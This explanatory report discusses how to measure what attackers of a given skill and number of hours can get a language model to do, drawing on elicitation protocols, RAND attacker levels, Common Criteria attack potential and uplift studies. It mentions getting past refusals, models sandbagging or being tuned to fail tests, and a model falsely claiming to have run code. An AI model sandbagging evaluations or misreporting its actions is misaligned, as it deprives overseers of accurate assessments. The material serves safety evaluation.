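# Attacker Expertise and Labor Hours as Measures of What an AI Model Can Be Made to Do

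## What does it mean for a capability to be within an attacker's reach?

Developers and some governments test large language models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results depend on the model, who works with it, and for how long. A beginner who types a question into a chat window may get nothing useful from a model that a specialist can put to serious use after a week of adapting it. One way to account for this is to call a capability reachable if an attacker with a given level of expertise can bring it out within a given number of hours.

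### Working on a finished model

The simplest way to get more out of a model is prompting, which means choosing the text or other input the model responds to. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen task or dataset. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training.

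Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). Testers may give the model a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model critique one another's answers. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the computation used to train the model.

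A red team is a group of people who play the attacker to test a model or its safeguards. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the word mainly when asking whether the gain creates a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any gain. Two people can have the same capability within reach and get different uplift from it. For example, a fluent translator gains little from a translation program that helps a tourist a great deal.

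### Reach relative to a budget

Definitions of capability often leave out effort. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform "in specific conditions", and how competently it can perform them, but doesn't specify the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, formally defines a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training, but it sets no limit on the amount of work involved in either case.

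With the limit written in, the definition becomes:

*Model M has capability C relative to budget B if some modification affordable within B brings M's score on C's task above a threshold τ.*

A modification can be a prompt, a scaffold, a round of fine-tuning or any combination of them. Leaving the model unchanged also counts as a modification, one that uses no resources. The modification budget, B, is the limit on the resources the attacker may use. Resources used to find a modification count toward this limit, because a good prompt that takes a minute to type may have taken a month to discover.

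Enlarging the budget can therefore only add capabilities. Let A(B) be the set of modifications an attacker can make within budget B, and let B′ be at least as large as B in every respect. Everything in A(B) is then also in A(B′), so the best score within B′ is at least as high as the best score within B, and any capability reachable within B is also reachable within B′. This holds even though too much fine-tuning can make a model worse, because the attacker need not use the whole budget and can go back to an earlier version if the score falls.

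The question "can the model do it?" can therefore be answered only for a stated budget B. At a budget of zero, only what the model does as it comes is within reach. At an unlimited budget, almost everything that any model could do is within reach, since the attacker could overwrite all the parameters and in effect train a new model. Neither extreme reveals much about M. The smallest budget that puts a capability within reach is more informative.

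Tests of hacking ability show how much the stated budget can matter. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular let AI models work on hacking tasks for much longer than usual. The budget was measured in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. The samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and all the tasks came from one field. AISI then ran large-budget tests in other fields, including mathematics, software engineering and healthcare, and reported in July 2026 that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate the strongest models.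 *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a low score at one restrictive budget may reflect the setup of the test rather than the model's ability.

### Units for the budget

Researchers have measured such budgets in several units, including training steps. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for 100 steps and let only a random fraction of the trainable parameters change. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. When 5% of the parameters could change, fine-tuning on examples of this behavior produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted fine-tuning. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure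 was zero. This difference between the behaviors disappeared when all the parameters could change. Kane and colleagues were looking for hidden tendencies rather than capabilities, but the pattern fits the definition, since a very small budget brings out nothing and a very large one brings out everything.

Compute is a broader unit that covers both training and running a model. Fine-tuning tends to need little of it. In the cases that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) collects, fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute and had its largest effects on narrow tasks.

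A budget can also limit data, most simply as a number of training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a finer measure: how much usable information, in bits, the model absorbs from the data. During the first pass through the training examples, they record how poorly the model predicts each correct answer just before learning from it. They subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples from each of these figures and add up the differences. They aim to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. An untouched model can score equally badly in both cases, but the latent capability may need so little data and compute that people with few resources could bring it out.

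*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) instead measures how accessible a capability is by the length of the soft prompt needed to elicit it. A soft prompt is a string of numbers that a computer optimizes and places in front of the model's input. The longer it has to be, the less accessible the capability. A very short soft prompt was enough to make a small model repeat a single token, while the model's chess kept improving with soft prompts hundreds of tokens long.

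Money is another of the attacker's resources. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Because money can buy all the other resources, an amount of money alone does not specify what the attacker does with it.

Budgets measured in steps, compute, data or prompt length leave out the person who decides what to train on, writes the scaffold and notices that a run has gone wrong. Two people with the same hardware and data can get very different results. A labor budget accounts for this by specifying a skill level s and a number of hours h. Testers already use labor this way to measure safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the refusals of two models released six months apart.

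### The frontier of skill and hours

The unit of labor is the skilled labor hour, one hour of active work by one person of a stated level of expertise. Ten people working for one hour use ten skilled labor hours. For a fixed model, task, score threshold, and amount of compute, data and money, let h(s) be the fewest skilled labor hours that people of skill level s need to bring the score above the threshold. If no number of hours is enough, h(s) is infinite. A budget of h hours at skill level s is enough to reach the capability exactly when h is at least h(s).

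The graph of h(s) against skill is a frontier, and only budgets on or above it put the capability within reach. The frontier never rises as skill increases if more skilled people can do everything that less skilled people can, at least as fast. People of equal skill differ in speed and luck, so measuring h(s) requires a convention, such as the number of hours within which half of them succeed.

Translating English into Kalamang, a small language of western New Guinea, is a harmless example. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests language models on Kalamang with one grammar book and about 3,300 matching examples in the two languages. Suppose three parties each try to make the same small open-weight model do this translation. Each has the grammar book, the examples and one rented graphics processor. The untouched model scores 5 on a scale where 100 is perfect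 translation. This score and all the figures that follow are invented.

The first party is a novice who has used chatbots but has never programmed. The novice raises the score to 20 within ten hours by pasting pages of the grammar into the prompt, then gets stuck. The novice has to learn fine-tuning from online tutorials to pass 40, and the whole effort takes 400 hours. The second is a competent machine-learning engineer with no knowledge of linguistics, who fine-tunes from the start and passes 40 after 60 hours. The third is a team of ten that includes both engineers and linguists. It passes 40 after 40 hours of combined work, or four hours per member.

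| Who does the work | Hours to pass a score of 40 (invented) | Hours to pass a score of 60 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 400 | No number is enough |
| Machine-learning engineer | 60 | 900 |
| Team of ten, in total | 40 | 300 |

With a threshold of 40 and a budget of 50 hours, only the team can reach the capability. With 100 hours the engineer can too, and with 500 hours so can the novice. A company that had one engineer test the model for 50 hours would report that it cannot translate Kalamang, even though the engineer would have reached the threshold with ten more hours. This is called under-elicitation, which means underestimating a model's capability by testing it with less skill or effort than a real attacker would apply.

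The threshold matters as much as the budget. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 adds 840 hours to the engineer's work and puts the task entirely out of the novice's reach. More graphics processors would also change these figures, because compute can replace some labor.

The example also shows that s is not really a single number, because the engineer and the linguists are skilled at different things. AISI likewise separates an attacker's technical ability, subject expertise and access to compute in its protocol. Security frameworks avoid this problem by sorting attackers into tiers that combine skill with number of people, time and money. The linguists could also write good translations themselves and train the model on them, which raises doubt about whether the capability was ever the model's.

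### How much effort a test should include

If reach depends on a budget, whoever tests a model has to choose one. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines that proposed measuring what is reachable with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort". It gave three reasons for not testing a model just as it is. Someone may steal the model, or obtain it openly, and then modify it. Even if no one modifies it, it is hard to know how much ability many users could draw out with clever prompting. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test while leaving most of its ability intact.

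METR's procedure does not require testers to do all of the work in advance. Testers fix shallow failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or count the affected runs as successes. For deeper failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept, they make a serious attempt to improve performance on a set of practice tasks, then accept any failures that remain in the real test. Finally, they state that they do not expect another team to do much better. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, and it gives no number for "moderate".

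A year later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy. Shah and colleagues write that elicitation should find the score a model can reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. But they point out that there will always be some way to improve the score, so the work has no natural end. A cautious evaluator could put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker would. Shah and colleagues consider this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and conclude that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

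Rules written since then partly answer this question. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One developer's policy has a similar rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policy at 75% on this point and called for more detail on the resources the developer assumes attackers have. A tester needs that detail to tell when the rule is met, and stating the attacker's skill level and hours of labor would supply much of it.

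Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do when given new inputs in real use. Only the first concerns an attacker's reach, so matching the attacker addresses only that one. The second has to deal with a model that deliberately does badly in tests, for instance, and counting an attacker's hours doesn't solve that problem.

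In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the attackers, and judging the result is, in Redwood Research's words, "a comparison of labor and skills". Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. Such a team could not match the whole community of people who work on open models, but it can read the methods that community publishes, as the terrorists can. The comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so testers have to repeat the exercise as methods improve.

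A successful red-team exercise is more conclusive than a failed one. The definition requires only that some modification the attacker has the skill and time to make works, so a red team that succeeds after 200 hours has proved that h(s) is at most 200 for people of its skill. If the team fails after 200 hours, it may have missed a modification that works.

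## How do security frameworks define attackers by skill and time?

A figure such as "200 hours" means little without a description of the person doing the work. Security specialists had to describe attackers long before language models existed, because how long a firewall holds also depends on who is attacking it. Some frameworks sort attackers into levels by skill, number of people, time and money, while others score each attack by the effort it takes.

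### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), an American research organization, defined five levels of "operational capacity" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how developers can prevent the theft of their models' parameters. Each level describes a reference operation by its number of people, their skill, the time they have and their budget. An attacker belongs to the lowest level whose reference operation is at least roughly as capable as the attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended the work to the theft of research methods.

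| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people with experience in a variety of relevant professions | One year | $10 million |
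| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

Level 1 covers many hobbyist hackers, and level 2 many individual professionals. Level 3 includes well-known criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organizations, and level 4 includes many state-sponsored groups. Level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A level 1 attacker starts with no infrastructure, while attackers at levels 4 and 5 can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

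Level 3 also includes insiders, such as a senior member of the developer's research team. An insider may have much less skill and money than a criminal group but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two together because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The level therefore reflects the cost of defense more than the amount of labor the attacker has.

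Comparing the levels with a labor budget requires a number for "several". The figures below treat it as five, and treat the unspecified "years" of level 5 as five years, assuming full-time work of 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

| Level | Person-years | Skilled labor hours | Money per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 40 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 200 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8,300 | $240,000 |
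| 4 | 100 | 200,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 10 million | $200,000 |

The figures for every level except level 4 depend on the meaning of "several" or "years". If both mean three instead of five, the money per person-year at those levels rises by two-thirds. If both mean seven, it falls by a little under a third.

From level 1 to level 5, labor grows 250,000-fold, but the budget per person-year stays within a factor of five. The budget therefore adds little information beyond the number of people and the duration. The steps between levels are also uneven. Labor grows about 40-fold between levels 2 and 3, and an engineer who works alone on an open-weight model for a year, or 2,000 hours, falls between them. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to pick the one that fits best, then adjust for the differences.

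It is unclear whether the money includes wages. RAND calls it the "total budget" for the specific operation, which suggests that it does. In that case, $100,000 per person-year at level 4 has to cover an experienced professional's pay, equipment, travel and any bribes, which would be tight in a country with high salaries. But an intelligence agency pays its staff whether or not a particular operation goes ahead, and a hobbyist at level 1 probably earns nothing from the attack. RAND also warns that for states with large existing investments, the marginal cost of an attack is much lower than its full cost. This supports reading the money as only what the operation adds to existing spending.

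The two readings lead to different modification budgets. If a level 2 attacker's $10,000 has to pay for five weeks of work, little is left for renting graphics processors. If the work is unpaid, all $10,000 can go toward compute. A budget that lists hours and money separately should therefore exclude wages from the money to avoid counting the same labor twice.

### From stealing a model to modifying one

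RAND analyzed only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights (parameters). It excluded both the misuse of models through legitimate access and models whose developers have published the weights. Applying the levels to prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning is therefore an extrapolation.

Hours are the easiest part of these levels to apply to AI models. By hours alone, the 60 hours of work that the engineer needed in the invented Kalamang example would take at least a level 2 attacker, and the 900 hours for the higher threshold would take at least level 3. Redwood Research's red team of 100 full-time contractors would match the labor of a level 4 operation if it worked for a year.

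The descriptions of skill apply poorly to fine-tuning a model because they refer to information security, human intelligence gathering and physical operations, which are of little help in choosing training data. Ten people who are excellent at breaking into networks might fine-tune a model no better than ten beginners. Much of the infrastructure is also irrelevant, since nobody needs legal cover or intercepted phone calls to work on a downloaded model. The attacker does need compute, but the definitions don't specify a separate amount of it.

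Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. But they consider fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting techniques relatively cheap and simple, so small teams or even individuals could use them to get more out of publicly available models. An attacker who could never steal a well-protected model may thus be able to modify a public one, so the same attacker can be at one level for theft and another for modification.

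Someone who wants to misuse a closed model may have to steal its weights and then bring out the capability they want. RAND considers misuse "eminently feasible" once the attacker has the weights. The attacker then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the compute to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. This applies to what the model can already do. A capability that takes months of fine-tuning to bring out would add those months to the time spent on the theft.

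RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each attacker level would be to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. It then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand attackers of the corresponding capacity. In a similar exercise, experts could rate how likely one team at a given level is to bring out a given capability by modifying a model. Their ratings would probably be more reliable for weaker attackers, since RAND's experts agreed much more closely about levels 1 to 3 than about levels 4 and 5.

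### Points for effort

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) is the evaluation manual of an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and printers. Evaluators use it to decide whether a product can withstand an attacker of a stated strength. They measure that strength as "attack potential", a point score for the effort an attack requires.

The evaluator first lists the ways someone might attack the product, then gives each attack points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Elapsed time includes the time to find the weakness, develop a method and carry out the attack. A modification budget likewise includes the search for a method.

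| Elapsed time | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 |
| Up to one week | 1 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Up to one month | 4 |
| Up to two months | 7 |
| Up to three months | 10 |
| Up to four months | 13 |
| Up to five months | 15 |
| Up to six months | 17 |
| More than six months | 19 |

Expertise has four grades. A layman, who has no particular expertise, scores 0. A proficient person, who is familiar with how products of this type behave, scores 3. An expert, who also knows the underlying algorithms, hardware and methods of attack, scores 6. An attack scores 8 if separate steps require experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Studies of AI misuse often call their least skilled attacker a novice, but that person may be educated and lack only training in the task.

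The other three factors concern access and tools. Knowledge of the product ranges from 0 points for public information to 11 for information known to only a few people at the developer. Window of opportunity ranges from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or at least 100 copies of the product. Equipment ranges from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of specially made tools. For a downloaded open-weight model, access is unlimited and much of the necessary information is public. The score would then depend mostly on time, expertise and equipment, which roughly correspond to a labor budget plus compute.

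The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with Basic attack potential is enough, 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer states in advance which of these attackers the product will resist. If the developer claimed resistance to High attack potential, the product fails when an attack worth 21 points succeeds. If the claim was only for Moderate, the same attack would not fail the product, and the weakness would count as "residual", meaning it exists but is too hard for the assumed attacker to exploit.

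These values apply to current certificates. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists certificates numbered 2026 that use the 2022 edition of the manual, although ISO (2026) published a new edition of its parallel standard that May.

### Two worked examples

IPA, a Japanese government agency that promotes information technology, gives two examples in a guide to the method. In the first, an expert finds an attack tool on the internet, modifies it to fit the product and succeeds within two weeks. In the second, a proficient person downloads a tool that already works and succeeds within a day. IPA assumes the conditions least favorable to the product where the examples don't specify them, so two of the factors score 0 in both examples.

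| Factor | Expert modifies a tool | Proficient person uses a ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

The first attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential, so a product that must resist only Basic attackers still passes, but one that must resist Enhanced-Basic attackers fails. A Basic attacker can carry out the second attack, so both products fail.

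IPA wrote its guide for an older version of the manual, but its time and expertise points and two lowest bands match those in the 2022 edition.

The examples differ in whether someone has already published a tool that works on this product. IPA stresses that the availability of such a tool can greatly change the score, however sophisticated the tool's inner workings are. The first attacker needs expertise and two weeks to modify the tool, but once that attacker shares it, the next may need neither. A score is therefore valid only for a particular date. IPA tells evaluators to use up-to-date information rather than rely on earlier evaluations, because a new tool or faster hardware can reduce the effort an attack takes. Shared tools for modifying AI models could also make old estimates of attacker hours too high.

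### The cheapest attack decides

There is usually more than one way to attack a product, and each way has its own score. IPA gives the example of guessing a password. A layman can type in guesses over a long period, or a proficient person can use many computers to find the password quickly. Suppose the layman needs two months, and the proficient person needs a day with hundreds of linked computers, which count as specialized equipment. The layman's attack scores 7 for time and 0 for everything else. The proficient person's attack scores 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for the same total.

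Common Criteria requires evaluators to consider all such scenarios, and a single success within the level the product claims to resist is enough to fail it. In symbols, let P(a) be the total number of points for attack a:

*P(a) = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment*

The product's resistance depends on the smallest P(a) among all the attacks that work, so adding harder attacks to the list doesn't change it. If the top of the claimed band is L points, the product passes only if this minimum is greater than L.

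Reachability likewise depends only on the working modification that takes the least effort. As with a successful red-team exercise, the lowest score an evaluator finds is an upper limit on the effort a real attacker would need.

Scoring attacks one at a time can also make a product look stronger than it is. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses may each appear hard to exploit but deserve a lower difficulty rating together, because one can make another easier to use. Likewise, a prompt and a round of fine-tuning could each fall short of a threshold but pass it together.

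Reachability is judged against a modification budget that limits each resource separately, so unused money doesn't make up for missing skill unless the attacker hires someone. Attack potential, by contrast, combines all the factors into one total, so more time or better equipment can offset a lack of expertise. Developers can avoid this offsetting by specifying the factors individually, for instance by assuming that attackers are experts with specialized equipment. Common Criteria permits such a description, which is much closer to an attacker tier.

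### The exchange rate between skill and time

Points for expertise and time are added together, which sets how much time a given amount of skill is worth. The following combinations have the same total if the other three factors are equal.

| Points for time and expertise | Layman | Proficient person | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Two months | One month | One week |
| 10 | Three months | Two months | One month |
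| 13 | Four months | Three months | Two months |

Each row resembles the frontier h(s), the hours needed at each level of skill, but the points table sets the row's shape in advance. The layman has almost nine times as long as the expert at 7 points, three times as long at 10 points, and twice as long at 13 points. Between one month and four, each additional month adds 3 points, the same as one step up from layman to proficient or from proficient to expert, so each step in skill saves one month of work anywhere in that range.

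It seems more natural to think of skill as speed. If an expert works three times as fast as a layman, the expert saves two months on a job that takes the layman three, and four months on a job that takes six. A scale could represent this by giving points for the logarithm of time, so that every doubling adds the same number of points. A fixed bonus for expertise would then correspond to a fixed ratio of hours. Neither version works for a task that a layman cannot do at all. The evaluator has to recognize such cases and not count the layman's attack as successful.

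The points also leave out the number of people. Suppose an attack takes ten person-months of proficient work, which a team can divide perfectly. If elapsed time means calendar time, as the name suggests, ten proficient people can finish within a month and score 4 for time and 3 for expertise, because several proficient people together still count as proficient. One person working alone scores 19 and 3. The same labor therefore totals 7 for the team, which is Basic attack potential, and 22 for the lone worker, which is High. Measuring skilled labor hours has the opposite weakness, since the team and the lone worker count as equal even when the work is hard to divide.

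The scale also caps both factors. Time earns no more points after six months, and expertise earns at most 8. The attackers at RAND's levels 4 and 5 would both score 27 for these two factors, although the level 5 operation involves about 50 times as much labor. This may not matter for a standard that certifies printers, because any score over 24 already counts as Beyond High. A scale for attackers on AI models would have to extend further to distinguish a large company from a state.

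Common Criteria says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. It also notes that the factors are often not independent. For example, an attacker with little expertise can make less use of good equipment, so adding separate points for expertise and equipment can't capture how one affects the other. The points are best understood as a convention that lets different laboratories apply the same rule.

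Some technologies have their own attack potential tables. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has one for these devices that includes the number of samples an attacker needs as a factor. For AI, ISO is developing a table for image recognition based on deep learning, for uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959* describes the scope as open to other fields. But the way the table weighs factors such as skill and time against each other might not transfer to language models, because defeating a face recognition system is a different task from bringing out a language model's capabilities.

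### Do evaluators agree?

An arbitrary scale is still useful if everyone applies it the same way. IPA says one purpose of the method is for any accredited laboratory to reach the same result. But evaluators must make many judgments, such as whether someone who knows a product type well is proficient or expert. That choice alone changes the score by 3 points, and the Enhanced-Basic band is only 4 points wide.

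Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, repeat an earlier criticism in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that the manual's approach to analyzing weaknesses is too generic, abstract and subjective. They wanted to save evaluators time by estimating attack potential from CVSS, a widely used severity score for software weaknesses. They compared the two measures for 20 weaknesses. Their better formula gave the correct attack potential band for 12, underestimated the effort for four and overestimated it for the other four.

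Malacario and colleagues chose all 20 weaknesses from the same evaluator because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently, and they recommend a user guide to make scoring more consistent. Their precaution shows that people who work with the scale expect disagreement, but the size of that disagreement can't be measured with data from one evaluator. Several evaluators would have to score the same attacks independently. The same test would be useful for anyone who estimates the hours needed to modify an AI model.

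Evaluators can also agree with one another and still be wrong about real attackers. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, contrasts laboratories, which have limited resources and varying expertise, with expert attackers who have unlimited resources. That is a worst case, as most attackers have limits too. He argues more persuasively that a laboratory can do well when a product is used in a restricted environment, because outsiders have little access to it and know little about it. When anyone can obtain the product, a laboratory has trouble keeping up with everyone else who is studying it. Anyone can obtain an open-weight model, and a laboratory that falls behind will under-elicit it.

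Ruiz Gualda also questions the manual's rule that evaluators at the two lowest levels of testing don't have to know specific conference papers or detailed university theses. The 2022 edition keeps this rule. It limits the cost of an evaluation, but real attackers can read the papers. Researchers publish many elicitation methods for AI models openly, so a similar rule there could lead testers to overestimate the hours an attacker needs.

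A European standard, EN 17640, sets the evaluator's time instead of estimating the attacker's. According to iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task takes, so that a laboratory can plan how long an evaluation will last. For an AI model, this approach would produce a result such as "one machine-learning engineer tried for 100 hours and did not pass the threshold". This result requires no exchange rate between skill and time, but it covers only the combination the laboratory tried. Estimating the result for a less skilled attacker with more time would again require an exchange rate, this time based on measurements of how people at different skill levels perform.

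## What do "novice" and "expert" mean, and how can expertise be measured?

AI developers base many of their safety rules on an attacker with little skill, whom some call a novice. But their descriptions of this attacker cover different people.

### The low-skill attacker

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for a hypothetical AI assistant. It defines a novice as an individual with "little to no experience relevant to the risk domain" and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

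The large developers define attackers in voluntary policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") create known threats. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further, mainly to improve monitoring, security and the training of safe behavior.

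Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for known types of weapons. It applies to models that can significantly help individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its attackers as "low to medium resourced actors" and doesn't mention skill. The framework's glossary doesn't define the phrase, but Google adds that such actors are unlikely to be as capable of stealing a model as RAND's level 3 attackers, so even "medium" resources seem to be less than ten experienced professionals and $1 million.

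The table applies the four descriptions to four invented people.

| Person | "Little to no experience" and under $30,000 (Clymer) | "Basic relevant technical background" (OpenAI) | "Basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic) | "Low to medium resourced" (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History graduate with $10,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| History graduate with $50,000 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Physics graduate with $10,000 | Yes | Depends on what is "relevant" | Yes | Yes |
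| Biology graduate with two years of laboratory work and $10,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The history graduate and the biology graduate each have $10,000, but Clymer and colleagues count only the history graduate as a novice, while OpenAI and Anthropic count only the biology graduate. A model that helped only biology graduates would therefore cross both companies' thresholds without helping anyone the safety case counts as a novice. Google's description covers both graduates, and it would also cover a world-class virologist with no funding.

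The three companies don't say how long the attacker works. They also measure the model's help against different starting points. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with and without the assistant being assessed, so help that other chatbots already provide wouldn't count as uplift.

Descriptions of the skilled attacker differ even more. A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but OpenAI doesn't define "expert". A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent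 doctorates from top international universities.

A model that helps only a leading specialist could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the team would still have to recruit the specialist. Google has no separate threshold for experts in this field. For cyberattacks, neither Google's threshold nor OpenAI's "High" threshold mentions the attacker's skill.

### Three skills behind one label

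All these descriptions, where they mention skill, refer to a person's general education or knowledge of the field of attack. Getting a language model to do something difficult can take at least three kinds of skill:

- Machine-learning engineering is the ability to fine-tune a model, build a scaffold and find out why a training run failed.
- Domain knowledge is knowledge of the task itself. It helps a person choose training data, ask useful questions and recognize a wrong answer.
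- Skill at working with models includes giving a model the information it needs, breaking a job into parts and knowing when to check its work.

A person can be an expert in any one of these and a novice in the other two. The Kalamang translation example is a harmless illustration.

| Person | Machine-learning engineering | Domain knowledge (Kalamang grammar) | Working with models |
|---|---|---|---|
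| Engineer who trains image classifiers and has never used a chatbot | Expert | Novice | Novice |
| Field linguist who has never used a chatbot | Novice | Expert | Novice |
| Office worker who has used chatbots every day for three years | Novice | Novice | Expert |

The value of each skill depends on what the attacker can do to the model. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window has little use for machine-learning engineering. If the model's parameters are public, the engineer can fine-tune it and the linguist cannot, but the engineer may miss mistakes in the training examples that the linguist would notice.

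Anthropic's example of a STEM degree groups these skills together. A computer science graduate and a biology graduate both fit the description. The first may be able to fine-tune an open-weight model but know no more biology than a history graduate, while the second may never have written a program. They could take very different numbers of hours to bring out the same capability.

The hours needed, h(s), therefore depend on three ratings instead of one. Working together, the engineer and the linguist could have the better of their two ratings for each skill, though they would spend some time explaining things to each other.

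### What people get out of the same model

Medical advice clearly shows the difference between a model's ability and what a user gets from it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what the patient might have and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

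| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. In the conversations, users often left out important symptoms. The models gave both good and bad suggestions, and users had trouble telling them apart. A test of the models alone would have greatly overestimated what these users could do with them. But the study had no group of doctors using the same models, so its results don't show how much of the difference medical training would have removed. The models also date from 2024.

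*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organizations, found much larger benefits. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four task sets with expert results, the novices with models also beat the experts, who worked without them.

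Although the models helped the novices outscore many experts, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. On those tasks, the novices would have done better to copy the model's answer, so their lack of skill still lowered their scores. They had little domain knowledge, and the result suggests that many were also not very good at working with models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

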